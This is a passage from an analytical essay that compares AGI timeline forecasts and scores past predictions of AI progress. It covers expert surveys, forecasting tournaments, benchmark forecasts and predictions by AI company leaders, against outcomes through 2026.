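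Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to "melt away" soon afterwards. This would also remove much of the difference between proofs and ordinary jobs for AI, so a person's timeline depends largely on whether they expect automated research to have these effects.

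Cindy Wu objects that research is harder to check than it looks, because improving a score depends on first choosing one that a model can't cheat on. Wu thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague aims into such measures. Patel replies that good measures already exist. Researchers can easily calculate a language model's error in predicting text it wasn't trained on, and they can time how fast a system masters a new video game.

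Patel is right that an AI could improve on these measures without human judges. But prediction error is only a rough measure of usefulness, and the video-game test comes closer to measuring what current systems lack.

Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did. Most of the gains from data came from filtering it better and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without expertise in any other field. A fixed supply of real-world data may therefore limit progress less than Erdil assumes. But the study used at most about $100,000 of computing, so it can't show that the same is true of the largest models.

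The clearest test would be whether a company's models could improve faster and faster for a year while its computing power for research stayed about the same. If they did, Erdil should move much closer to Kokotajlo's view. If AI did nearly all of a company's research throughout 2027 and progress stayed at twice its old pace, Kokotajlo should move towards Erdil's view.

### Who still defends a century

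Besides Brooks, the economist Robin Hanson still thinks AGI probably won't arrive until 2150. Erdil wrote in 2025 that another economist, William Nordhaus, believed we "might have more than 100 years left" before AI transformed the world, though this describes a possibility rather than a best guess. Andrew Ng's 2024 estimate of many decades or longer doesn't rule out a century.

Hotz scorns people who expect a sudden takeoff. He still thinks machines or some hybrid will probably succeed humanity in the long run, but he gives no date.

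More researchers think AGI could take a century than expect it to take that long. LEAP's experts, for example, gave a conditional median of 2050 but a 20% chance that most of the panel would not agree before 2100 that AGI existed.

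## How well the forecasts have done so far

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050, but many of the people who make such forecasts have also made short-range ones that we can now check. Since 2022, most of them have underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters and the public have usually underestimated it the most and AI experts less, while the heads of AI companies have tended to predict dates that were slightly too early.

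### ESPAI's milestones

In the 2016 ESPAI, researchers also said when they expected 32 narrower tasks to become feasible. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the answers six and a half years later. The researchers' probabilities implied that about nine of the tasks should have become feasible by then, and Levermore judged that ten had.

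Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average across all the tasks of

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19, or 0.21 in another copy of Levermore's analysis. They would have done worse, between 0.26 and 0.29, if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long or to come one and a half times as soon.

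The researchers had a good idea of the overall pace but were less sure which tasks would come first. Someone who knew that ten of the 32 tasks would happen, but not which ten, could have scored 0.21 by giving each a 31% chance, and the researchers did about as well. They did know something about the order, because their score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks at random. Text generation and coding came sooner than they expected, and robotics and game playing came later.

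In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander made a similar comparison and added the answers from the 2022 survey. The table shows some of the tasks and how Alexander judged their outcomes in 2023.

| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | First done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
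| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not by 2023 |

By Alexander's count, six tasks came earlier than the 2016 medians and six later. Against the 2022 medians, nine came earlier and none later. That contrast is partly an artifact of the count's timing, because the earliest 2022 median was 2024 and a year after the survey no task could yet be late.

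The 2022 respondents still did badly. They had given eight of those nine tasks less than a 10% chance of coming so soon, and well-calibrated forecasts would have produced only about three such surprises among the 32 tasks on the list. AI could already do three of the nine when the survey went out, including the poker task, and respondents may have assumed that AI Impacts wouldn't ask about tasks already achieved. But that wouldn't explain their forecasts for the five tasks that ChatGPT managed three months after the survey closed, which they had placed four to ten years away.

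Alexander suspects that many researchers choose a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical task's forecast date moved three years later, half of the six years it would have moved if the wait had stayed the same. For the history essay, the 2016 forecast of seven years was right, but the 2022 forecast of about three years was much too long. If Alexander is right, the good score for 2016 was partly due to luck.

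The forecasts for the theorem task have since proved the furthest off. AI met that standard by September 2026 at the latest, 40 years earlier than the 2016 median forecast and 11 years earlier than the 2022 one. The 2016 median was 2026 for nine other tasks that AI hadn't managed by 2023, including writing a Top 40 song and beating the best human runners over five kilometres. If the 2016 respondents were as well calibrated as they looked, AI should have managed about half of those nine by now.

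### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI.

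| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad gold came three years after the forecasts, sooner than either group expected. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, the experts had expected it in 2030, after eight years, and the superforecasters in 2035, after thirteen.

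The four results favour the experts over the superforecasters, but they aren't independent, because all four are tests of language models and anyone who underestimated those models would probably have missed all four. It is safer to treat them as one or two surprises, each favouring the experts by about three to one. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which comes from dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each result and multiplying the four ratios.

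The experts' advantage may also come partly from expecting more of technology in general. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did, and the superforecasters expected 32 times as much.

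Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant didn't beat computer forecasts that assumed nothing would change or that extended the current trend. Those forecasts were hard to beat because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, though even the median didn't clearly beat the trend-based forecasts.

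Metaculus has also been weaker on AI than on other subjects. Alexander describes an analysis by Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no Metaculus questions, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with a formula that uses only how often something has happened before. The forecasters beat the formula by 1.25 points overall and by 0.88 on AI questions. Either AI is harder to predict or Metaculus asks harder questions about it.

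### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The 421 people who took AI Digest's survey around the end of 2024 were very different from ESPAI's respondents. Most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or X posts, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
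| RE-Bench (AI research problems, human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
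| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The group's benchmark forecasts were about right. They were too low on hacking and computer use, slightly too high on fixing software, and almost exact on AI research problems and FrontierMath. But the accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, so the two errors nearly cancelled.

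The revenue forecast was the furthest off. The survey's starting figure relied on OpenAI revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. If the median forecaster had applied the same growth to the correct figure, the forecast would have been about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth. Epoch AI found that many respondents had assumed revenue would double or triple, but it grew by a factor of 4.8.

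Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across all seven questions in the table, 77% of these ranges contained it, close to the 80% expected, though only 58% did on revenue. By contrast, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for 90% ranges for AI in 2027 and found them far too narrow. On one question about programming contests, the ranges overlapped so little that no result could fall within more than half of them. AI Digest's ranges were optional, so the people who gave them may have been unusually careful.

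People who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better on the benchmarks than people who expected it later. Their average scores were −0.014 and +0.059, on a scale that ran from about −6 to 2. A gap at least that large would appear by chance 39% of the time if the groups were equally good.

Some forecasters with early dates did well. Ajeya Cotra came third. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports the ranks of three of the project's staff, out of 413 entrants: Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. It names only staff who agreed to be named. Each of these three did worst on a benchmark where he had expected faster progress than occurred, which is the error one would expect from people with short timelines.

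### Todd's review

Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review covers the 18 months in which AI sped up, and nearly every forecast in it predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd made several of the forecasts in August 2025 as a member of LEAP's panel.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
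| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most people: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | Just over 3 hours in spring |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most people: 4% | 5.7% |

Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel on both benchmarks, so the typical panellist missed by even more. But his forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

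The time horizon is an especially clear case because LEAP's members gave their forecasts so late. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened the question on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. That exceeded the public's median almost eight months early and was close to the other two.

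Going from 1.5 hours to 3.5 in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. That was METR's original estimate, and the trend had been faster since 2024. The experts' median forecast was that AI would not reach eight hours until 2030. Together, the two medians imply about 1.2 doublings in the last eight months of 2026, then another 1.2 over more than three years. The two medians may reflect different people's forecasts, but few of these forecasts can have come from extending the trend.

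In these answers, superforecasters expected the eight-hour horizon in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in 2037. Todd ranked superforecasters and the public as having underestimated progress most. That fits the 2022 tournament and his 18 months as a whole, but superforecasters may no longer expect slower progress than experts do.

He judged "AI 2027" one of the most accurate forecasts of the period because events had moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Some developments came faster than it predicted. "AI 2027" predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that, if METR was right about Anthropic, AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

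Todd chose which forecasts to review and graded his own, so his scoring is less independent than the tournament's. But the main numbers are easy to check, and his own failures are prominent among them.

### Company leaders

The heads of AI companies have mostly erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as missed:

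- Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years.
- Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months.

The only one of the five predictions to come true, that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came from a bet between two AI safety researchers. The five were chosen for being high-profile, and two of them, Hinton's and the Olympiad prediction, didn't come from company leaders, so they can't show how accurate company leaders are in general. The website also graded Hinton on a claim he didn't make. He predicted how well machines would read scans, but the website counted radiologists,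 whose numbers in the United States rose 17% between 2014 and 2023. A hospital might keep its radiologists even if a program read scans better than they did.

Amodei's forecast is harder to grade. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reported it as applying to all code, and The Information noted when the six months were up. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that people often misread Amodei, who said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all code after twelve months. It also warns that he has an incentive to imply that his prediction came true. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so he seems to have been early rather than badly wrong about those companies.

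In August 2026, Musk predicted that AI would be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, complains that Musk merely pushed back his old date. The complaint is fair, because Musk's predicted date was about 20 months away in April 2024 and still about 16 months away when he made the new forecast more than two years later. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars each time and got no reply.

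Todd nevertheless thinks the leaders were only a little too optimistic. He says that anyone who expected what they promised in six months to take six to eighteen would have done pretty well. That can be true even if the leaders missed most of their deadlines, because counting hits and misses treats a prediction that is three months late the same as one that is thirty years late. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute noted that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about superintelligence. AI then exceeded the panel's forecasts on mathematics and revenue.

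The leaders' largest claims haven't reached their deadlines. According to Gizmodo, Amodei said at Davos in early 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things "by 2026 or 2027". Altman thought AGI would probably arrive during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Under Todd's rule, which multiplies the predicted wait by one to three, Amodei's forecast would come true between the end of 2027 and late 2033. But the rule comes from forecasts that looked a few months ahead, and nobody knows whether it works for one that looks three years ahead.

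### What follows for AGI dates

When AI passes a test years earlier than a forecaster expected, the forecaster can move their AGI date earlier or decide that the test measured less than they thought. The test scores don't show which response is right. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Someone with a long timeline may agree with Lifland about how quickly scores will rise and still think, as Erdil does, that high scores are a poor guide to AGI.

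AI overtook the human baseline on RE-Bench in 2025, almost exactly as the median forecaster predicted. But the benchmark's tasks are well defined and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the score perfectly and still been wrong to expect that AI could then take over research.

Accuracy on benchmarks so far does not favor 2030 over later dates for HLMI, because forecasters with later dates were just as accurate. The AI Futures Project says AI would "naively" be on track for HLMI in 2030, since AI Digest's forecasters were about right on benchmarks and had a median of 2030. The same reasoning, applied to the forecasters with later dates, would support 2040 or 2060.

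Revenue is harder for people with long timelines to dismiss, because customers pay for what they find useful. Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel's remark that AI was becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predicted, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predicted. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, though revenue may be an exception. But a company may pay for a tool that makes its programmers faster even if the tool can't replace any of them, and the lack of a large effect on employment is consistent with this.

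Doubts about benchmarks are most credible from forecasters who raised them before AI did well on the tests. Erdil was arguing for long timelines before the 2026 results came in. Forecasters deserve somewhat less trust if they used test scores to argue that AGI was far off and decided the scores meant little only after AI passed the tests.

The scored period is also short, and nearly all of it falls within a single boom. Anyone who habitually expects fast progress would have done well between 2022 and 2026, but would do badly if investment or the gains from reinforcement learning stopped. A single development can make many forecasts right or wrong at once, since the same reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, hacking and computer use. Researchers made the 2016 ESPAI forecasts well before the boom, and neither Levermore nor Alexander found that those forecasts generally underestimated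 the pace of progress.

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no relation to how likely they thought a global catastrophe was by 2100. Those beliefs are about risk, so the result doesn't bear directly on AGI dates, but it is a reason not to assume that people who forecast the near term well are also right about the distant future.

One of the tournament's remaining questions is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts put the chance at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one (0.99 to 0.91).
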